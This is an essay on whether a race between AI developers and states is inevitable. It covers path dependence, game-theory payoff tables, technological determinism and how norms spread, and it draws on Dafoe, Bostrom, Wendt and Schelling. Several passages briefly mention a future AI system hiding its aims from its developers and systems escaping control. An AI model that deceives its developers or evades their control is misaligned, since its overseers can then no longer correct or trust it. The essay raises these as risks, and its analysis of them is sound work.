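# Is a race to advanced AI inevitable? Path dependence in how AI developers and states behave

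## What it would mean for the path to be fixed

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These frontier developers compete with one another, and their governments compete too, because each expects military and economic advantages from the technology. Politicians and executives often call this a race. In the sense that matters for safety, a race is competition in which the parties accept more risk than they otherwise would, in order to be first or to avoid falling behind. Some people think rivalry makes such a race unavoidable, while others think it depends on choices that companies and states have yet to make.

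Both views were expressed in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company and its rivals must slow down, and he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Within days, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

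The case for rivalry is that if a hostile power will build the technology anyway, holding back only gives it the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that such talk helps to bring about the competition it describes.

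People mean different things when they call something inevitable. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described the passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", yet called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. These claims are consistent, because a technology may be sure to arrive while the conduct of its builders remains open. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks "depend heavily on the choices" people make. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, went further that month in an essay summarised in Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026). He argued that assuming superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) must come, and that the only problem is to build it safely, leaves out other choices.

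### Three claims that sound alike

A person who says that the race was "predetermined" may mean that it happens whatever anyone does. This is a very strong claim, because it implies that the parties would still race under different presidents, companies and laws. It resembles technological determinism, as described in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). The strong form of that theory holds that technology develops by an internal logic and dictates social change. A weaker form allows society to influence technology but still gives technical momentum the larger role. To refute the strong claim about AI, a critic needs only one credible way that the same parties, with the same incentives, could have avoided a race.

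A more modest claim is that the race is likely but avoidable. For example, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says that global cooperation on AI appears unlikely before major incidents occur. This forecast tells us little about what would happen after an incident, and someone who believes the race is inevitable could also accept it. They would still disagree with someone who thinks the race is avoidable about whether trying to prevent it is worthwhile, since even a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a dangerous race may justify a great deal of work. A race wouldn't settle this disagreement, because people on both sides would have expected one.

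It is also possible that several outcomes are stable and that earlier events determine which one occurs. The same underlying conditions could support either a world of racing developers or a world of careful ones, and whichever came about would tend to persist. Restraint would take constant effort if a race were "likely but avoidable", but here one intervention at the right moment could establish restraint that then largely sustains itself.

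The path could be open and still be beyond anyone's control. The result of a coin toss, for example, is open until the coin lands, but nobody steers it. The historian Alex Roland, whose work Jedlička discusses, says that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. But when dozens of companies and several governments are each making that decision, the combined result can be something that none of them chose.

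### Competition, racing and cooperation

Competition in AI need not be a race to a finish line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes four kinds: a simple race to a benchmark, with a single winner; an arms race, dominated by secrecy and denial; an innovation race, with many rounds and many winners; and a platform race, decided by how widely a product spreads among users and developers. The United States government has favoured the first description, and its AI Action Plan likens the contest to the space race. An article in Lawfare objects that AI has no endpoint comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. The Harvard economist Jason Furman makes the same point in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, adding that the best model will matter for cybersecurity and some research but much less for everyone else.

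The objection is sound, but it does not rule out racing. Furman also observes that the companies' valuations and capital spending look like those of firms trying to win a market where the winner takes most. People who believe there is a finish line can cut corners to reach it, even if it does not exist.

Cooperation covers more than treaties. It includes restraint, which means delaying, limiting or forgoing a technology one could build, as when a company postpones a training run or a state chooses not to develop a weapon. It also includes shared safety rules, such as common tests before release or matching national laws. Companies can exchange information about attacks and failures, and states can keep a hotline for accidents. Formal agreements range from industry compacts to treaties and usually call for verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. One proposal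 may combine several of these forms. Quartz reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

Companies and states face different obstacles to slowing down. A government can bind every company on its territory to the same rule, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. If competing companies instead agree among themselves to slow down, the authorities may treat the agreement as collusion, as UA.News' Chinese-language report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes.

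### Path dependence and the urn

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the underlying conditions. This usually happens because the process reinforces itself, so that each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely or more rewarding. Werner argued in 2024 that the more the West framed AI as a winner-take-all contest, the more China felt compelled to accelerate, and that Chinese acceleration then seemed to justify the Western framing. She did not measure this feedback loop.

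Lock-in is a state in which switching course has become too costly or too improbable to expect. Jedlička, who draws on the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes it less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, organisational routines, the need to coordinate with others and sometimes small accidents. His example is the width of railway track. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between rival gauges. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the spread of a single standard. Once track has been laid and rolling stock built to fit it, even a better gauge is unlikely to replace the existing one.

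A critical juncture is a short period in which several courses are open and choices have unusually lasting effects. Historians can often identify one afterwards, but it is harder to recognise one while it is happening. People do try, as when Wang wrote that humanity's actions "over the next year" would greatly affect the world to come, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

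The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model that makes path dependence precise. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4.

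After two draws, the result is two reds, two blacks or one of each, each with probability 1/3. After *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely, with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Every run starts with the same contents and follows the same rules. The share of red balls gradually settles in each run, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and at the start no value is more likely than another.

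Early draws have the most influence. At any moment the expected long-run share of red equals the present share, because the possible rise and the possible fall, each weighted by its probability, cancel. With two red balls and one black, for example, a red draw has probability 2/3 and raises the share by 1/12, while a black draw has probability 1/3 and lowers it by 1/6. Before the first draw the expected share is 1/2, and drawing red raises it to 2/3. Once the urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, drawing red raises it only to 51/101, an increase of about half a percentage point. A reversal becomes steadily less probable but never impossible, since there is always a black ball to draw.

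The Pólya urn has limits as a model of history. A red followed by a black leaves the same contents as a black followed by a red, so order matters only because early draws change the odds of later ones. In real cases, an early event may rule out an option altogether. The draws are also random, so the outcome is open but nobody controls it. An observer of one long run could not tell the Pólya urn from an ordinary urn, where someone picked the share of red at random beforehand and each drawn ball is simply put back, because both produce the same patterns of draws. To tell them apart, the observer would have to restart the same urn from its original contents and see whether the share of red came out differently.

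### Two payoff tables

Companies and governments take each other into account when they make decisions. Game theorists represent this with a table of payoffs. In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose once between being careful and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers, which are illustrative rather than measured, show how good each result is for each developer, with A's payoff first.

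In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by being careful. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone, is therefore for both to race. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

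Trusting B does not give A a reason to be careful. Suppose A expects B to be careful with probability *p*. Care is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The advantage of racing is 1 + *p*, which grows as A becomes more confident in B. In a single play of this game, the race happens whatever the players expect. Avoiding it requires either different payoffs, created for instance by a law with penalties, or repeated dealings between the same parties, which change the calculation.

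A stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Cooperating is best if the other side cooperates and racing is best if it does not:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers care if B is careful (4 against 3) and racing if B races (2 against 0). Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If B is careful with the same probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. A does at least as well with care when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3.

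That threshold is high. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or take care gets an average of 2.5 from racing and 2 from care, so it races, even though both would prefer mutual care. History matters because a kept or broken promise can move *p* across the threshold, after which each side's conduct confirms the other's expectation.

The threshold also depends on how badly a lone careful party fares. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, being careful becomes the better choice at *p* = 1/2. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is relevant to this payoff. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers would have less to copy if the United States slowed down, so a unilateral slowdown might reduce the American lead by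 less than is commonly expected by people who assume that China would continue at the same rate and eventually take the lead.

Which table fits AI depends mostly on whether a party does better by racing alone than when both take care. Anyone who expects the winner to gain lasting dominance will see a prisoner's dilemma. Furman's view that systems going rogue would be a shared problem points towards the stag hunt, because winning alone is worth less if the winner's own system may escape control. The parties may also disagree about which game they are in. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt, A races, and B races too because it expects A to.

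Several kinds of evidence bear on which picture is right, but none is sufficient. Theoretical arguments can expose a premise on which a claim of inevitability depends, but they do not measure how well the premise holds. Formal models give exact conditions under which the outcome depends on history, but only for the payoffs the modeller has assumed. Experiments test path dependence most directly because they can repeat the same starting situation many times, though participants play for small stakes and know it. The record of earlier technologies has real stakes but few cases, and writers tend to choose the cases after learning how they ended; Jedlička treats such analogies as mainly heuristic. The conduct of AI developers and states up to December 2026 is the evidence closest to the question, but it is a single case and is still unfolding.

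## Arguments that competition is unavoidable, and the replies

Four arguments support the view that companies and states will race regardless of what anyone prefers. The first is that groups that decline a powerful technology lose out to groups that adopt it. The second is that people eventually build whatever they can, the third is that no authority can restrain states, and the fourth is that a single defector can ruin any agreement. People often treat these as one argument, but each has its own premises and weak point.

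### Competition as selection

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, accepts that invention opens a door, but adds that military and economic competition forces people through it. He developed the argument as an academic in the 2010s and restated it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

The argument is that a new technology gives its users an advantage, so one group adopts it even if every other group would rather leave it alone. That group becomes richer or stronger, and the others must copy it or lose resources to it. Eventually, only groups that use the technology remain. Nobody has to want this result, and most people may regret it.

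Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the skill. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe thinks the Japanese had made a real choice, but that it lasted only as long as stronger powers left them alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom.

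Dafoe argues that competition shapes long-run trends in technology, not that it dictates every technical choice. The most important condition on his argument is the scale at which one looks. A historian who studies a single invention closely finds people with rival ideas making decisions, while one who compares centuries finds steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe compares this to water, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples and the Moon explains the tides. The argument also requires strong competition, and he accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era.

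One reply is that selection works too slowly to matter here. Japan's choice lasted about two hundred years, whereas the transition to advanced AI may take only a few years. Another is that one group's unusual decision makes little difference to the overall pattern among many competing groups, but could change the outcome when the competitors are two leading states and a handful of companies.

This reply is incomplete, because people can anticipate being eliminated by competition and adapt beforehand, which Dafoe calls "vicarious selection." Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. Similarly, a government can imagine being overtaken and change its policy before it loses anything. This kind of selection could take effect within a year. However, it depends on beliefs about what a rival will do, which may be wrong. A government that races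 because it expects to fall behind is acting on a forecast that new evidence or a rival's reassurances could change.

Rapid AI progress may also shorten the time that selection needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely. At that rate, a country that delayed for six months would miss as much progress as five years normally bring. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are describing a path on which developers continue "without collectively agreeing to slow down", so their forecast cannot show that such an agreement is impossible.

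Even if the selection argument succeeds, it shows only that groups will adopt useful AI, not that they will neglect safety, since a system that its owner cannot control is not very useful. Dafoe points out that companies already have a commercial reason to make their assistants safe and obedient. The market gives them less reason to prepare for problems that today's products do not have, such as a future system that hides its aims from its developers. In his thesis, Dafoe also placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a civilisation may defeat its neighbours and then fail because it cannot live within its environment. A race that ended in a loss of control over AI would be similar, since the traits that won the competition would also have destroyed the winner.

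### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that neglecting a technology only delays it. As instruments and general knowledge improve, a technology that once required a huge programme comes to require only a tiny effort, or someone reaches the same capability by another route.

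The history of AI gives this some support. Dafoe noted in his interview with 80,000 Hours that researchers understood how to train neural networks by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce a network's errors) long before the method had much impact, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with the method. If the original researchers had missed the idea, someone else would probably have found it soon after.

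Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even while other research continued. Someone could also accept the conjecture and still expect technological development to stop before it is complete.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies very little about a race. Bostrom observes that it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour into her journey but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. The conjecture is likewise only about where technological development ends up. It doesn't settle who builds a technology, when they build it, what they build first or what safeguards they use. Bostrom writes that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and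 culture, on people's choices and on chance, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The conjecture would hold whether a reckless race produced advanced AI in 2030 or a cautious international project produced it in 2080.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, says the conjecture in a sense denies path dependence, though only over the whole span of history. A technology can still take a very long time to arrive. One of his examples is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. He notes that the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. If so, the delay of about 170 years had little to do with technical limits.

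Changing the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as delaying them. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Differential technology development means deliberately using such effects by speeding up technologies that reduce a risk and slowing down those that increase it. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have designed before the car.

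If the conjecture is true, however, nobody can expect a single decision against advanced AI to last forever while other research continues. Computing and scientific knowledge would keep improving, so defying that decision would take less and less effort. Temporary restraint is easier to defend, but its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

### States without a higher authority

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states. The argument from anarchy is that each state must look after its own security, which these scholars call self-help, because nobody can force other states to keep their promises or reliably rescue it from attack. A state cannot be certain of its neighbours' intentions, and the weapons it acquires for protection could also be used to attack them. The result is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes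 for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond.

AI could make this dilemma unusually severe. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. If AI systems begin to improve AI research, a small lead could also grow very quickly. Some analysts fear that such a lead would let a state find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligent AI. But the fear alone might make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

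Rendall and colleagues nevertheless do not think a race is inevitable. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. This advice makes sense only if the parties' actions can weaken or strengthen the security dilemma.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (1992) argued in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* that anarchy, the absence of an authority above states, does not by itself make them compete. He accepted that states live in a competitive, self-help world, but saw self-help as an institution they had created through their dealings with one another. Anarchy permits war without causing anyone to start one, so state A has to defend itself against state B only if something else leads B to attack. Whether A regards B as a threat depends on how the two have come to understand each other. American military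 power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, and Soviet missiles worried Washington in a way that British missiles did not.

Davide Fiammenghi (2018), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, answers on behalf of realism, the school that Wendt was criticising. He argues that its leading theorist, Kenneth Waltz, claimed that competition continues unless all states, or almost all, become permanently peaceful, and never assumed that all states are selfish or aggressive. If state A dislikes the ideology of state C but fears state B, it may have to ally with C anyway. Three states with entirely different cultures could face the same situation in another century and do the same thing. Fiammenghi agrees with Wendt that states' identities can change, but thinks it very unlikely that they will all change in the same direction at once.

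This explains well why states have not escaped rivalry altogether, but restraint in AI would not require an end to rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they remained adversaries. An agreement on AI would also need to include, at first, only the states that can build the most advanced systems, so the condition that almost all states be peaceful is much stricter than necessary.

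Fiammenghi's account of the security dilemma also suggests that early choices matter. He describes the dilemma as a vicious circle that becomes more dangerous as states act and react, and says that anarchy does not make them assume the worst from the beginning. If he is right, two states early in the circle have options that they will lack after ten years of mutual suspicion. Wendt's argument similarly implies that states may find a rivalry very difficult to undo even if they created it through their own past dealings, which is less encouraging for Washington and Beijing.

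### The single defector

Restraint could also fail because of one unwilling developer. If every major developer except one agreed to stop, the exception would carry on, take the lead and expose everyone to the danger the others were trying to avoid. Each developer can foresee this, so none stops. This argument doesn't depend on a general theory about states, and it applies to companies as well.

The argument that competition is unavoidable is most persuasive when many parties could build the technology. Suppose each party to an agreement has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for a year, independently of the others. With 20 parties, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 per cent. With four parties, it is about 81 per cent. An agreement among fewer parties has fewer ways to fail, even though the parties' decisions are not independent in reality. One party's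 breach gives the others a reason to break the agreement too, while its compliance reassures them.

Training a frontier model requires expensive chips and expertise, which limits the number of possible defectors. According to Jedlička, seven large American technology companies and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies. China is developing its own industry, but the total number of organisations at the frontier is small.

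Sandberg reviewed attempts to ban or control technologies and found that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Frontier AI training needs expensive infrastructure that is hard to hide, but companies and governments strongly want the results, and no single authority covers both the United States and China. Sandberg also found that none of the bans was completely effective, so the value of a ban depends on how much a defector could achieve.

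Copying a model is much easier than training one. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers a model acquires in training (its weights) so that anyone can download, run and modify it. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption with export controls. Sandberg explains that the policy largely failed because computer code is so easy to move. Model weights are easy to move too. Controls on chips may limit who can train the next frontier model, but they cannot withdraw models that developers have already published.

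How long a lead protects developers who slow down depends on how quickly followers catch up. If Chinese developers are only about half a year behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, American companies that agreed only among themselves to slow down could not count on a lead of several years. But followers would slow down too, because they would have less American work to copy. They might still overtake the leaders, though probably later than the present gap suggests.

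This helps only against a defector that is behind, because a company already at the frontier does not need a leader to copy. The single-defector argument is therefore strong against any agreement that omits a leading developer. It is weaker against an agreement that omits a follower, provided that the leaders limit what they publish and monitor the follower's progress.

### Malleable early, rigid later

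None of these arguments proves that a race is unavoidable, but that does not mean early choices will decide whether one happens. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill made the general case that early choices matter. He argued that values and institutions are often easy to reshape for a period and then harden, as molten glass does when it cools. While several groups are still competing to define an institution, a modest effort can decide its form. Later, it is harder to change because people have built laws and careers around it, and those who benefit from it have the power to defend it.

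The United States Constitution fits this pattern fairly well. The states ratified eleven of its 27 amendments by 1795 and have ratified only one since 1971. But a severe shock can make a rigid institution easier to change again. The states ratified no amendments between 1804 and 1865, and then three in about four years after the Civil War.

New technologies can become difficult to change in a similar way. Sandberg notes that the first technology in a field may set the standard for later ones, attract users who draw in more users, and shape the regulations that its successors must follow. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe uses the term "technological momentum" for the inertia that large systems acquire once people have invested in them. His example is American cities, which spread out around the car, so that it is now hard to create dense centres for pedestrians.

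The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such stories suggest. They reasoned that someone can profit by fixing a costly mistake. If most people would be better off with a different standard, its owner can cut the price, lend out equipment or insure early buyers against loss until enough people have switched. If nobody does this, switching may cost more than it is worth, and people are then right to stay with what they have, even if they would choose differently with a fresh start.

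Dafoe has a similar view of technology. He says claims of path dependence are "probably overstated", including the claim that early investment could have made electric cars, wind power or solar power succeed much sooner. He thinks the costs and benefits of the options usually mattered more than anyone's early choices.

The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis applies better to products than to a race between states. Their mechanism works only if someone can collect part of the gain from a correction. If the United States and China stopped a dangerous race, billions of people would be safer, but no investor could charge them for it, buy out one of the governments, or sue it for breaking its word. Profit may even discourage restraint, because a company that loses money by being careful has a reason to stop being careful. We can therefore reasonably expect markets to replace a poor AI design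 that happened to come first, but not to end a race that is profitable for the companies in it.

### An open outcome that nobody controls

Even if early events matter, the outcome may be beyond anyone's control, like a coin toss. An outcome is open if at least two results are still possible. To steer it away from a race, someone must be able to take an action that makes a race less likely, and must know enough to distinguish that action beforehand from ones that would have no effect or make a race more likely.

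Dafoe discusses a possibility he takes from Langdon Winner, a scholar of technology, that people may introduce one invention after another without foreseeing the consequences. Neither an underlying structure nor human choice would then determine the course of history, which would change direction haphazardly.

According to Dafoe, steering technology successfully would usually require someone to identify two paths that are both viable with some extra effort, and to predict their consequences well enough to choose the better one. That person would also have to choose a path that others are not already choosing, or persuade an organisation with enough resources to change direction. Dafoe considers each of these difficult. Anyone who could reliably identify the next viable technology could build a very good business on it, and a technology's indirect effects are even harder to foresee.

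Timing makes this harder. According to the Collingridge dilemma, which Sandberg mentions, the people affected by a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. MacAskill's early period of malleability is therefore also likely to be a time when few of these people know about the technology.

Other people's reactions can also cancel the effect of an action. Dafoe discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned about the safety of advanced AI developed it, and companies then used it to make their assistants more useful. Dafoe suggests that without this work the market might have produced a similar method about two years later. If so, the researchers made the method available sooner but had little effect on the longer course of events. Dafoe still thinks safety research is a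 good investment, and he recommends concentrating on work that companies would not otherwise do in time.

Dafoe is more hopeful about decisions made in a crisis. He believes much depends on the ideas and character of the few people making them, which is one reason he left academic research to advise the leaders of DeepMind. Those people may be able to steer the outcome, but for everyone else it may depend on who happens to hold office or run a company at the time.

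The distinction also affects how governments should prepare. Suppose a serious AI accident next year would bring the United States and China together, while the same accident three years later, after relations had worsened, would lead each to blame the other. Nobody can choose when an accident happens, but the two governments could agree in advance how to exchange information after one, which would improve the chance of a cooperative response whenever it happened.

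## How early norms, precedents and talk of a race shape later behaviour

A plan that governments agree on before a crisis is useful only if they follow it during the crisis. Norms and precedents sometimes keep people on an earlier course even without a treaty. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, with some consequences for breaking it, and a precedent is an earlier act that others cite or copy in similar cases. People use both to predict what others will do, and organisations come to depend on them. Breaking them can damage a reputation, and legislators may turn them into law.

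### Precedents as focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described an informal set of puzzles about how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Players won only if their choices fitted together. In one puzzle, two commanders had to divide a map with a river on it, and any overlap or gap between their lines meant a clash. Fourteen of the 22 people on one side drew their line exactly along the river, as did 14 on the other side. The 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. The river was a focal point, a choice that each person makes because they expect the others to expect it.

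The status quo can also be a focal point. In another puzzle, one player held a sheet marked with an X and the other held a blank sheet. Each could change their sheet or leave it alone, and they won only if exactly one X remained, with $3 for whoever held it and $2 for the other. Eighteen of 22 people with the X left it there, and 14 of 19 with the blank sheet left it blank, although this meant accepting the smaller prize. If we pair these answers at random, about 65 per cent of pairs win, compared with 50 per cent if everyone tosses a coin. The samples were small, but the results suggest how a precedent could lead a party to accept an arrangement that favours someone else.

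Enemies can coordinate in this way too. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese attacks came from North Korea. Schelling (2005) recounted in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria kept to this rule by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

His main example was the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons and wanted to remove it. By 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used the atom bomb for "19 peril-filled years" and that using it now would be "a political decision of the highest order". By then some nuclear weapons were smaller than the largest conventional bombs, so the distinction did not depend on size. But once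 an army had used even a small one, it would have had no equally obvious place to stop.

Schelling did not recall American officials worrying much during the Korean War about destroying a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. They held back for other reasons, and the tradition grew out of those decisions. Later leaders protected it deliberately. A useful precedent can therefore begin without anyone intending to set one.

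A focal point helps only if the parties want to coordinate. A record of careful conduct can therefore make care the better choice in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### Organisations that depend on an early decision

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson explained that early decisions are often especially hard to reverse in politics because they reinforce themselves, a process economists call increasing returns. Setting up an institution takes a lot of resources, so its members prefer to keep the one they have. They also become better at working within it. It is more valuable to each member when others use it too, and people who expect it to last make plans that help it last.

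Politics adds further obstacles to change. Citizens cannot switch to a different army the way dissatisfied customers can switch to another company. People struggle to tell which policy caused which result, so they tend to accept information that fits their existing view and disregard the rest. The drawbacks of a change usually come before its benefits, which may arrive under another government. Pierson cites David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who refused to spend political capital on a problem expected in 2010 because it was "some other guy's problem". Politicians also make rules difficult to repeal because they expect their opponents to win office eventually.

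Political organisations can last a very long time. Pierson reports Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations, each of which had at some time since the 1830s enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or 0.5 per cent for groups open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. The study included only associations that had become very large, so it shows that successful organisations persist, but not that most organisations do.

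Suppose a government first responds to advanced AI by creating an agency that tests models before release. Companies will hire people to deal with the agency, auditors will build businesses around its tests, and all of them will have reasons to defend it. If the government instead starts with a large programme to beat a rival, the contractors and regions that receive the money will defend that programme.

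But Pierson also says that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric measures. This is easiest when the main difficulty is coordination, and much harder when the switch itself is expensive. Adopting a common format for reporting AI accidents would therefore be easier than closing a national AI programme.

### Reputation and law

Governments often try to justify breaking a norm even when nobody can punish them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the example of the United States, which explained at length why it still needed landmines in South Korea. It would have had no reason to do so without a norm against landmines.

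Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments comply with norms because they want to appear legitimate, fit in with similar states, and be well thought of. Citizens may also judge their own government by what other countries think of it. Such pressure should work best on states that are unsure of their standing, and they cite an argument that this is why Japan accepted international norms about refugees more readily than Germany did. The argument is less encouraging for AI, since the United States and China can bear more disapproval than most countries.

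A treaty or statute makes a norm more precise. It can define a violation and establish who investigates it, so that other parties can respond together. Once a norm is law, states can also train people to follow it. After European states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864, the Red Cross helped them teach soldiers the new rules and publicised violations. Legislators abroad may copy an existing law instead of drafting their own. Scott writes in *Beyond the Space Race* that the European Union hopes to repeat with AI the influence its data protection law had on other countries. Copying saves effort, but it can also spread a poor definition that later legislators find hard to correct.

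### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed people try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Other governments then adopt the norm quickly under pressure from those that already have. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

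Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries adopted it between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, about one every four years. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, more than two a year. Every country that adopted it before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some later adopters faced none. The acceleration may also be partly due to the many countries that became independent or wrote new constitutions after the Second World War.

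Norms rarely reached a tipping point before a third of all states had adopted them. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Small groups have also tipped in laboratory experiments. Still, scholars identified the one-third threshold after norms had succeeded, so it is a weak guide to norms that are still emerging.

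Which states agree also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France both made landmines, so their support counted for more than that of a country that made none. A norm against racing to build advanced AI has very few critical states. An understanding between the United States and China could matter a great deal before any other country joined, while sixty governments without frontier developers could adopt the norm with almost no direct effect.

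Norms spread more easily when they are clear, or when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. It also helps if a new norm resembles an accepted one. The ban on chemical weapons gained support from its similarity to older prohibitions on poison. Wars and economic crises can also help by discrediting old ideas and making room for new ones. These advantages do not guarantee success. Many of the people who campaigned successfully against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against alcohol never became widely accepted.

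By these standards, a ban on AI-generated images of child abuse should spread easily. A norm against developing AI too quickly should spread less easily, because "too quickly" is vague and the worst harms have not happened. Its supporters might do better with a narrower rule, such as requiring a human decision before any nuclear launch.

### Precedents for conflict

The same mechanisms can entrench hostility. Once a government cuts off a rival's supplies, doing so again becomes normal, and the rival will invest in doing without them. Werner describes how China answered American restrictions on advanced chips by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own semiconductor industry. The companies that receive this money may lose customers if trade returns to normal, so they have a reason to oppose reconciliation.

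The size of this effect is uncertain. Werner notes that the fund was the third of its kind in ten years, so China had begun to subsidise its chip industry well before the American controls of 2022. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

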